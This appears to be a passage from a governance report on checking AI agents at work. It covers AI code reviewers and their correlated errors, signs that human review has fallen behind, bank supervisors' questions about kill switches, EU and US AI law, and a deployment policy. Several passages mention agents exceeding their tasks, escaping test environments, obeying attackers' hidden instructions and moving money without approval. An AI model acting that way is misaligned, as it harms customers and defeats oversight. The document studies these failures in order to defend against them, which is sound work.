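If people can't keep up with reviews, a company can have a second model check the first. The case for this is strong for single commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that it had let through, so having them check every command as well would have added about half a percentage point. The automated check still missed 11% of commands that were plainly dangerous, so an agent that can reach live payments also needs a hard limit.

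Judging whether a piece of work is correct is harder. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on old code changes that had each introduced a known bug, and counted how often the bug appeared among the reviewer's five most serious comments. On open-source code, the best model found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught at the time, and 64.2% of those that came to light only after the change was merged. The 64.2% is impressive because human reviewers had missed all of those bugs.

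The results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs information that isn't in the change itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test using functions that were wrong only by the rules of a particular trade, such as an insurance calculation that divided by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number. How often AI reviewers found the fault ranged from never to every time, depending on the function and the model. Similarly, an AI reviewer can't apply the haulage company's rule against charging for a second delivery attempt unless someone has written that rule down.

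In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether AI reviewers catch code that passes the ordinary tests but is still wrong. Three Claude models reviewed 90 changes, 55 of them labelled wrong and 35 correct. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong ones. The team includes people from a company that builds an AI review tool, so it had no motive to make AI review look bad. But the labels are open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

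The team found that about one in six changes in this setting is wrong despite passing the ordinary tests, or 100 of every 600. The best reviewer would let 45 of those 100 through. If it also rejected about 9% of the good changes, the average over all settings, it would accept about 500 changes in total, and the share of wrong ones would fall from 17% to 9%. Reviews by the largest model cost about nine cents each, which is a bargain for a first filter, but relying on them alone would be reckless.

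Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes:

chance that both miss a fault = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first has

If two reviewers each miss 45% of faults and their errors are independent, about 20% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses four-fifths of what the first missed, 36% get past both, and the second review has achieved little.

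AI models often make the same mistakes. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also examines how mistakes become more alike as models improve. So as models become better reviewers individually, they may become less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

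Choosing a reviewer from another developer probably helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Song works alone and could not confirm that some of the same-model records were unedited output, so the result is a tentative reason to try a mixed pair but does not prove that it works.

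In the capacity formula, a good AI reviewer lowers the share of items that need a person. A company should lower that share only for types of work where it has planted errors and found that the AI reviewer catches at least as many as its people do. For the rest, people should judge the code themselves before they see the AI's verdict, because an AI's approval is the kind of advice that the puzzle-solvers and radiologists found hard to overrule.

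### Sixteen hours, or three, or half of one

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours. Those are hours of skilled human work, not hours that the model runs, as Anthropic noted about an earlier METR figure in a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A manager who has seen headlines about how long a model can work by itself might misread the figure, infer that the model can do two days' work unattended, and think all this checking is less necessary.

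The 16-hour horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, it is only about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Even then, one task in five fails, an error rate few companies would accept from a bookkeeper.

The two figures allow a rough guess at stricter standards. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. A curve of that type through both points is:

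odds of success = (16 ÷ task length in hours)^0.83

For a three-hour task, the odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%. The model would reach 95% on tasks of about half an hour and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. The last two figures are far from the measured points, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. But they explain why a model with a horizon of two working days may still need someone to check its work on short tasks, such as an invoice.

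METR can also score most of its tasks automatically, whereas in an office a person usually has to check whether the result is right. If an agent finishes 40 three-hour tasks overnight with an 80% success rate, about eight of the results will be wrong, and nobody will know which ones. A longer horizon therefore tends to increase the hours in the capacity formula, because the agent produces more work in bigger pieces.

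### Five signs that the checkers have fallen behind

A company can exceed its review capacity for months without noticing, because reviewers keep approving code. Five signs can reveal the problem. There is no industry standard for a healthy backlog or a normal review, so the limits proposed here come from the company's own figures, ideally from two or three months before it expanded its use of AI. The numbers in the table are invented for the team with 120 reviewer hours.

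| Sign | What to count | Normal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing backlog | hours of unreviewed work on Friday | 10 to 25 | over 25 on three Fridays in a row |
| Falling review time | share of reviews under 20 minutes, for changes of similar size | 25% | 50% |
| Planted errors missed | errors caught out of 20 planted each month | 16 | 12 or fewer |
| Faults found later by customers | serious faults reported each month | 4 | 9 or more |
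| Actions nobody can explain | unexplained actions among 40 picked at random each month | 2 | 6 or more, or one that moved money or changed a live system |

A backlog can shrink because less of the work gets careful review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least about 66 hours at the worst point. The delay then fell because more of the work skipped careful human review. For pull requests that got a written comment, the same measure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush. The team should therefore record both the backlog and the share of changes that people review, and count a fall in that share as a breach unless somebody decided on it in advance.

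Review time needs similar care. Shen and colleagues cite records from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent on each pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Longer changes take longer to read, so the average can rise even while people skim. Comparing changes of similar size avoids this problem. Only a quarter of reviews used to take less than the 20 minutes in the table. If half do, the typical review is as short as a hasty one used to be.

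Planting errors is the most direct test because it measures what the team catches. Someone outside the review team adds an error to a real change, keeps a list, and makes sure that none of the planted errors goes live. Reviewers should know that this happens but not when. At half an hour each, 20 planted errors take ten hours a month, about 2% of the team's time. A team that catches 80% of errors on average would catch 12 or fewer of the 20 by chance about one month in 31, so a result that low probably means that something has changed. The errors should resemble the ones the agent makes, and some should come late in the day, when Anthropic's testers would have been at their worst. The haulage company can do the same with a few wrong invoices, as its outside tester did.

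The team should limit the number of faults that customers find, not the rate relative to output. If output doubles and the rate stays flat, the team's performance looks steady while customers find twice as many faults. If four a month is normal, a month with nine or more would occur by chance about once in four years. Each fault should count towards the month in which the team released the change, because a fault that surfaces in June may date from March, when the reviewers were busiest. Recent months will therefore look better than they are, because some of their faults won't have surfaced yet.

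To find actions that nobody can explain, a manager picks 40 agent actions from the logs of the systems the agents worked on. For each one, she asks the person responsible what the agent did, why, and who allowed it. The person may look things up but may not ask the agent, which can produce a convincing reason for anything. Running the same exercise on changes made by people gives the fairest baseline, since no team can explain everything. The limit on unexplained actions is stricter for payments and live systems, where even one is an incident.

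If each of the five measures has a 3% chance of crossing its limit by accident in a given month, at least one will give a false alarm in about 14% of months. One breach is a reason to find the cause, while two in the same month are a reason to give the agents less work until the figures recover. Telling the reviewers to go faster would clear the backlog but make the other four measures worse.

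## What bank supervisors and AI laws ask of adopters

The haulage company can decide for itself how to check its agents and whom to tell about the results, but a bank has to answer to supervisors. In the spring of 2026 they worried mostly about what attackers might do with Mythos, but by the autumn American supervisors were also asking about the agents that banks ran themselves.

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from 13 October, describes questions about AI agents from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies asked what limits banks put on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, and whether banks can trace and audit agents' decisions. They also asked what stops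 an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut an agent down.

The story relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment, but Reuters had reported much the same in June. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that examiners were asking about "kill switches" and who may use them, suppliers' subcontractors, and exit plans. In both stories, the regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what a good answer would be.

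### What would count as an answer

An AI policy shows only what a bank intends to do, and EY's survey found that many companies with such policies could not detect unauthorised agents. The table lists suggested evidence that a bank would find harder to produce if its controls didn't work.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| What limits does the agent have? | its current permissions and payment caps, exported from the systems that enforce them | a policy granting "appropriate" access |
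| Who monitors and approves its actions? | last quarter's alerts, with who handled each one and how quickly | a picture of the dashboard |
| Can the bank trace its decisions? | a past decision, chosen by the examiner, that staff reconstruct from the bank's own logs | the agent's explanation of why it acted |
| What stops it exceeding its authority? | records of attempts to make it do so, including those that succeeded and what the bank then fixed | the developer's system card |
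| Do people remain in key decisions? | reviewers' workloads and the share of planted errors they catch | a list of approvers |
| How can the bank shut it down? | a timed drill, and the name of the person who may order a shutdown | a statement that a kill switch exists |
| What if a supplier fails? | a list of suppliers and the models behind their products, and a tested substitute | a termination clause |

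The shutdown question shows why the drill needs a clock:

payments before the stop = payments per minute × minutes to notice, decide and stop

Suppose an agent makes ten payments a minute. If a monitor takes four minutes to detect a fault, the manager on duty takes eight to decide, and the agent takes one to stop, 130 payments go out. With a cap of two payments a minute, only 26 would go out in the same 13 minutes. The bank also needs to show how it would find and reverse those 26 payments.

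The framework that the OCC published in November contains the most detailed official thinking on human involvement in key decisions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Either person may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop the action. It also includes a warning that a high volume of approvals can undermine the control, which is the problem of oversight capacity. A bank whose reviewers approve 400 items a day should expect the examiner to ask how long each review takes.

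### What binds a bank and what doesn't

American examiners have broad legal powers to look into a bank's affairs, so a bank can't refuse to discuss kill switches when a supervisor asks about them. But the supervisor's question is not a rule, and a bank doesn't break the law by giving a disappointing answer.

On 17 April the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer by relying on a model's output. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, excludes generative AI and agents from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that the guidance is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised a request for information on banks' use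 of AI, which would collect views but impose no requirements.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not cover AI agents, but two of its footnotes make clear that banks' use of them is still subject to supervision. Under the first, banks should use their existing risk management to determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. Under the second, supervisors may still act over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner would therefore not object to a bank's payment agent for departing from the April guidance, but might well object if the agent could empty an account without anyone noticing.

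Under the guidance, a bank that urgently needs to use a model before validating it should also tell the people affected about the model's limits and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A company that keeps bypassing its own governance to deploy agents urgently could usefully write down a similar procedure, so that urgent deployments get tighter limits instead of none.

The OCC's November framework fills much of the gap that the April guidance left, but only for examiners at the banks the OCC supervises. The agency announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order of 2 October, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers a simple customer-service bot as well as GPT-6 Astra. The agency acknowledges that it prepared the text with the help of AI.

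The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of the law firms that describe the framework advise banks to prepare anyway. These firms sell that kind of preparation, but their advice is reasonable because examiners may refer to the framework when they visit.

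The main principle in OCC (2026) is useful well outside banking. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow, and it gives less weight to how sophisticated the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Developers' capability thresholds instead rate what a model could do if the most dangerous users had it. A bank could therefore use Astra, which is rated Critical, for internal drafts under light controls, and still need strict controls for a cheap model that releases payments.

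Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest risk, covers systems with a person in control and no customer or financial data exposed. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The framework doesn't attach fixed controls to any tier, so two banks could put the same agent in Tier 1 and apply different controls to it.

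State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. The FDIC has asked for comments on its technology examinations and wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from well-controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to undo recent policies that, in her view, weaken examiners' enforcement powers. If she is right, banks may face tougher questions about AI but milder consequences for poor answers.

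In Europe the October questions were more about recovery. Supervisors asked euro-zone banks to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to look at recovery systems completely separate from their main ones, but did not plan new requirements. EU law already requires the kind of exit plans that American examiners ask about. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks must have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions.

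The Financial Stability Board is also working on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The board cannot legislate, so these practices become binding only if national authorities write them into their own rules, but a bank can still use them as an early sign of what several supervisors may ask. InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025) says the board worries, in its 2025 report on AI, that many banks could come to rely on the same few models and suppliers, and so make the same automated decisions at the same moment. A bank cannot detect this by testing its own agent, but it can tell its supervisor which models it depends on, which is probably why the authorities keep asking for maps of these dependencies.

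### The EU's duties for deployers

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for adopters, set out in Article 26, have not started yet. They apply to deployers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mostly on what a system is for. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or help decide who gets public benefits.

Matching invoices is not on the list, and neither is rescheduling a delivery. But suppose the haulage company opened a depot in Rotterdam and used AI to assign shifts according to each driver's past behaviour. That use is on the list, and the company would have to:

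- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend the use and inform the provider and the authorities;
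- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell the drivers and their representatives before it starts.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law, and they keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires.

The duty to suspend is the closest thing in the Act to a rule on how adopters should respond to warnings. An essay about the pace of AI is unlikely to give a company reason to think that its AI shift planner endangers anyone, but a provider's notice that the same version had given drivers elsewhere unsafe schedules probably would. No court has yet ruled on how specific a warning must be, so a company that keeps using a system in a borderline case would do well to record why.

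The delay comes from amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The first date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring and shift planning, whose duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The second applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A company that signs a three-year contract for a recruitment tool today will still be using it when the duties begin, so it should negotiate access to logs and usable instructions now. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

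An adopter can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. A manager may trigger these duties by setting up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants.

### What suppliers must tell the businesses that build on them

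Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, how people should oversee it, and how to collect its logs. These duties apply from the same later dates.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models. The documentation has to help these companies understand what the model can and cannot do. It covers the model's intended tasks, the uses its provider forbids, the technical requirements for building it into a product, and the kinds of data used in training.

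The documentation the Act requires is useful, but it goes to the software firm that builds a recruitment tool, not to the employer that buys it, so the employer has to ask the firm for what it needs. The documentation doesn't have to include a history of incidents. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to tell every customer. Many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An adopter that wants to hear about incidents therefore still needs notice terms in its own contract.

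American banks face the same chain of suppliers but have no equivalent right to information. Greenberg Traurig points out that a bank may have no contract with the developer of a model it depends on, because the model is built into another company's software, and that the bank is still accountable for its use of the tool. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests an AI addendum to contracts with software vendors, covering changes to the model, suppliers further down the chain, audit rights, and help with investigations.

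### When a false safety statement breaks the law

Developers' statements about safety used to be voluntary, and a developer whose statements proved wrong risked little beyond its reputation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed that for some statements by forbidding frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

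This makes some of a developer's statements stronger evidence for an adopter. A developer that falsely claims in its framework to test every new model for cyberattack ability before release could now be sued, as it could for a false claim in a prospectus. The effect is modest, because a million-dollar penalty is small for a company as rich as Anthropic, and the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so an adopter that relies on a particular promise should check that it is still there.

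SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a short list of routes such as help with biological weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model that escapes control. The law does not cover a sales representative's promise that an agent never pays the same invoice twice. The finance manager should have that promise written into the contract so her company can enforce it.

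Two further arguments are plausible but untested. The first is that the ban doesn't distinguish between reassurance and alarm, so a developer that knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic risk might also break it. That would give critics who suspect hype a legal remedy and give everyone else slightly more reason to believe the warnings. The second is that an omission might break the ban. For example, a court might find Astra's launch announcement misleading by itself because it left out the outside findings, or might decide that including them in the system card was enough.

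New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days in most cases. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as making a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. In both states incident reports go to officials, so an adopter shouldn't expect to receive one.

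Illinois goes further by requiring audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could be much more useful to an adopter than the threat of a fine, because it may reveal a false claim before anyone is harmed. Its value depends on what the auditor may examine and how much of the report customers can read. METR's investigation of Anthropic showed how much a developer's redactions can remove.

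The White House accord of 29 September also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

| Measure | When it applies | What happens if a developer breaks it |
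|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | since January 2026 | up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | from January 2027 | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois audits | from 2028 | an auditor may find the fault first |
| White House accord | signed September 2026 | no legal penalty in the accord itself |

An adopter should therefore give very little weight to a supplier's statement that it "complies with the White House accord" until an auditor has reported. The Federal Trade Commission has long pursued companies that break their published privacy policies, so lawyers could argue that a company deceives its customers if it publicly promises to follow the accord and then doesn't. Nobody has yet tested that argument on an AI safety promise.

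### Could directors be liable for ignoring a warning?

If a company changes nothing after its supplier's public warning and then suffers a serious loss, shareholders may sue the directors. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the doctrine from the 1996 Caremark case requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting important risks to the board, and to pay attention to those reports.

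Shareholders can win by showing either that directors utterly failed to set up any such system, or that directors had one and consciously failed to monitor it. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) joins the two with "or", although a law-firm article on Mondaq uses "and", which would make a claim even harder. Either way, shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and most claims fail for that reason.

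The same article argues that companies are adopting AI so quickly that even well-run ones may lack the minimum reporting system, and that no regulation tells directors when they have done enough. The second point is fair, but the cases on cyberattacks, probably the closest comparison, weigh against the first. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds software used by thousands of organisations. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cyber risk for more than two years. The Court of Chancery still dismissed their claim in 2022, because the board had assigned the subject to committees and the facts did not suggest bad faith. The court also doubted that the doctrine covers ordinary business risks where directors have broken no law.

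Two claims that survived early attempts to dismiss them involved a more direct danger, one in the company's central product, which was subject to safety law. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed in 2019 because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit over Boeing, whose directors had allegedly treated the first 737 MAX crash as a public-relations problem.

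By that standard, ignoring appeals as general as Amodei's essays would almost certainly not be enough. A warning that a model has crossed a capability threshold would not help the shareholders' case much more, unless the board knew that the company relied on that model for something vital.

A stronger case would combine several facts. Suppose a bank's supplier warns it that the exact model version its payment agent runs on has been moving customers' money without approval. The bank's risk chief gives the board this warning and a lawyer's advice that continuing may be an unsafe practice under banking law. The directors leave the agent running and ask no questions, and customers lose millions. A court could plausibly call that conscious disregard, but no Delaware court has yet decided such a case about AI, so the law is not settled.

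Even there, whether the directors knew about the warning and understood that it applied to them would matter more than whether it was public. Directors could answer most claims of this kind with a short entry in the board minutes recording who compared the warning with the company's systems, what they found, and why the board acted or didn't. If they considered the matter and chose badly, the law would normally treat that as a business decision.

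Good practice goes beyond avoiding liability. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) advises boards to make AI a regular agenda item and to invest in controls for agents, citing the incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. It also lists moving too slowly as one of the biggest risks and warns against governance so heavy that it paralyses the business. This is a law firm's advice, and directors do not breach any duty simply by rejecting it.

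The haulage company's directors owe duties under British company law, not Delaware law, including a duty to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. That duty is easier to breach than Caremark's because a breach doesn't require bad faith. But at a company of this size, the directors and shareholders may be the same few people, so a complaint is more likely to come from a customer whose delivery data was leaked.

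## A deployment policy built from the cases

Directors can record in the minutes how they handled a warning only if the company has a routine for handling warnings. Most of that routine can be built from the seven cases. Because the cases affect different companies and change different decisions, this section compares them in a table before combining them into a policy.

| Case | Kind of warning | Who is affected | What would confirm it | Decision it changes | How fast | What lifts the restriction |
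|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's appeals and delay | general appeal, partly backed by a sacrifice | companies planning around future models | outside measurements of the pace, tests of the company's own use | date of the next review | before the next long commitment | nothing to lift |
| Claude Mythos Preview | new ability to attack | anyone with systems on the internet | an outside test | patching deadlines, backups | days | nothing, since the ability spreads |
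| Hugging Face, Medicare and the gym | agents exceeding their task | companies whose agents work in similar conditions | the victim's account, an outside investigation | agents' permissions | the same day for a close match | a replay of the incident that the new controls stop |
| GPT-6 Astra | threshold crossed, with known changes in behaviour | companies that want to adopt it | the system card, a trial on past jobs | admission | before first use | a clean trial |
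| Fable 5 and Cursor | loss of supply | everyone who depends on the model | the supplier's notice, a failed request | which model runs | hours | the usual tests, rerun on the returned model |
| Twice as much code | none from outside | teams whose output outgrows their reviewers | planted errors and the other four signs | volume | within the week | figures back to normal for two months |
| Bank supervisors and AI laws | official question or legal duty | regulated firms, users of high-risk systems | the letter or the law itself | what evidence the company keeps | by the date set | a change in the rule |

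### Four responses

Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack both involved AI systems breaking into computers, but a company should respond to them differently. Patching servers faster helps a bank keep out attackers, but it doesn't stop the bank's own coding agent from publishing to the live website. The bank has to limit the agent's permissions to prevent that, and those limits won't stop an attacker who has found an unpatched server.

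When a model gains a new ability to attack, companies need stronger defences. If agents have exceeded their task in conditions like a company's own, that company's agents need fewer permissions. A company that loses a model needs a fallback, and a general appeal justifies an earlier review at most. Some warnings call for two of these responses. Astra's Critical rating was a reason for companies to patch faster, even if they would never use Astra, and for those that wanted to use it to test it carefully first.

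How much evidence a company needs depends on how expensive the response is. A restriction is worthwhile if

chance of the loss × size of the loss × share of it that the restriction prevents > cost of the restriction

Suppose that removing the coding agent's access to the haulage company's live website for a week costs £300 in extra work and would entirely prevent a £100,000 loss. Removing access is worthwhile if the chance of that loss during the week would otherwise be above 0.3%. The threshold for replacing the invoice agent with clerks for a year was 40%. A company can therefore reasonably remove one permission because of a credible but unconfirmed report, and still refuse to abandon the whole project on the same evidence.

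### The policy in seven steps

1. Log the warning, with its date, source, model and version. If it repeats an earlier warning, add it to the old entry, so that five articles about one essay don't look like five pieces of evidence.
2. Check its relevance against a list of the company's AI uses, with the five questions about model, tools, network, safeguards and length of task. A warning about attackers is relevant to any company with systems on the internet, whatever AI it runs.
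3. Weigh the evidence. Write down the claim about the company's own work that the warning is supposed to support, and ask how much likelier the warning is if that claim is true.
4. Choose the narrowest response that deals with the fault. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, points out in its incident-response framework that companies that can't see how far an AI incident has spread may shut down far more than they need to. Good logs therefore make restrictions cheaper.
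5. Name the person who decides. Anyone who runs an agent may cut its permissions at once, without asking. Only a named person outside the team that benefits from the agent may restore them.
6. Set an expiry date for the restriction, usually within a month.
7. Test before restoring access.

The policy needs a rule for restrictions that reach their expiry date before anyone has decided whether to renew them. Letting them all lapse can restore a dangerous permission because staff were busy, while keeping them all leaves the company with old bans that nobody can explain and that staff learn to work around. A reasonable compromise is to let a precaution lapse if the warning behind it is unconfirmed, and return the permissions the agent had already earned in its trial. A restriction imposed after a confirmed incident stays in force, and the overdue decision goes to the next manager up.

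US agencies now offer some advice on the last step for confirmed incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices that three agencies published on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though adopters can use them too. The agencies recommend checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before an agent resumes, replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and recording the decision and the remaining risk.

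The number of replays a company needs depends on the control. Testing an instruction to the model takes hundreds of runs, because sixty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 5%. For a block in the database, a few deliberate attempts by each possible route are enough, because the block works the same way whatever the agent's reasons are. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own aims, which may be of some help to companies that want to design larger tests.

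The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, so cases where an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions don't count. The distinction helps people who study why agents misbehave, but an adopter should log both kinds, since its customers lose the same money either way.

### The four gates

Warnings come at irregular times, but a company makes most of its important AI decisions on its own schedule. The gates apply to those decisions whether or not there has been a warning.

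| Gate | When it applies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | a new model, version or supplier | the model has passed a trial on past jobs, and a substitute exists, which may be a person |
| Wider permissions | a new system, kind of data or action, or a higher limit | nobody has found serious unexplained actions at the current tier, and either someone can undo the new action or a person approves it first |
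| Higher volume | growth of more than 10% | reviewers have the hours to check the extra work at their usual pace, and still catch planted errors at the usual rate |
| Continued use | every six months, and after a relevant confirmed warning | the use is still worth its cost, a timed shutdown works, and no restriction is overdue for a decision |

The 10% and the six months are starting points. A company whose reviewers have no spare time should use a lower figure than 10%.

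The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a good example of permission tiers. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, and for another 30% it proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

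The three questions are sensible, but Dayos's answers are sometimes too lenient. It lets the agent handle password resets alone because they are reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the first reset went to an impostor, nobody can take back the files the impostor has read. Dayos audits a sample of these requests afterwards, which might reveal the mistake but wouldn't undo it. When a company asks whether it can reverse an action, it should also consider what the action lets other people do.

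A company can give an agent a permission gradually. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company that IMDA also describes, runs its payroll with an agent. Before each month's run, the head of human resources caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the limits. A company could widen an agent's authority by raising such a cap a little at a time. The cap also works when people are slow to respond. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a US government workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

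### Stopping growth without a warning

A supplier can't see how long its customers' reviewers spend on each item, so it won't warn a company that its reviewers have fallen behind. The model may still be working as well as ever when this happens. The policy therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on suppliers. If any of the five signs that AI use has outrun oversight crosses its limit, the company may not expand any AI use that relies on those reviewers until someone has found the cause. Some of these alarms will be false, but delaying an expansion by a week to investigate one does little harm.

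Better models sometimes need less checking. If a new model halves the share of changes with serious faults from 5% to 2.5%, a team can go from 200 changes a week to 400 and still receive ten faulty ones. But if the reviewers hurry and miss two faults in five instead of one, four faults a week get through instead of two. The better model offsets the extra volume only if the reviews stay as good as before. A company that believes it can check less should measure the fault rate before deciding to, so that checking doesn't decline for months unnoticed.

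IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. A low rate may also mean that the agent is good. A company can tell which by planting errors, because attentive reviewers will reject those however good the agent is.

### Established practice and what is new here

The best-known general framework is the *AI RMF Core* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and most of the policy above has a counterpart in them. NIST counts public incident reports as evidence of how likely and how large a harm is. It expects organisations to decide whether a deployment should proceed, monitor risks from suppliers, plan for the failure of high-risk systems they don't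 own, and assign responsibility for switching off systems that don't work as intended. It also expects senior executives to take responsibility for these decisions.

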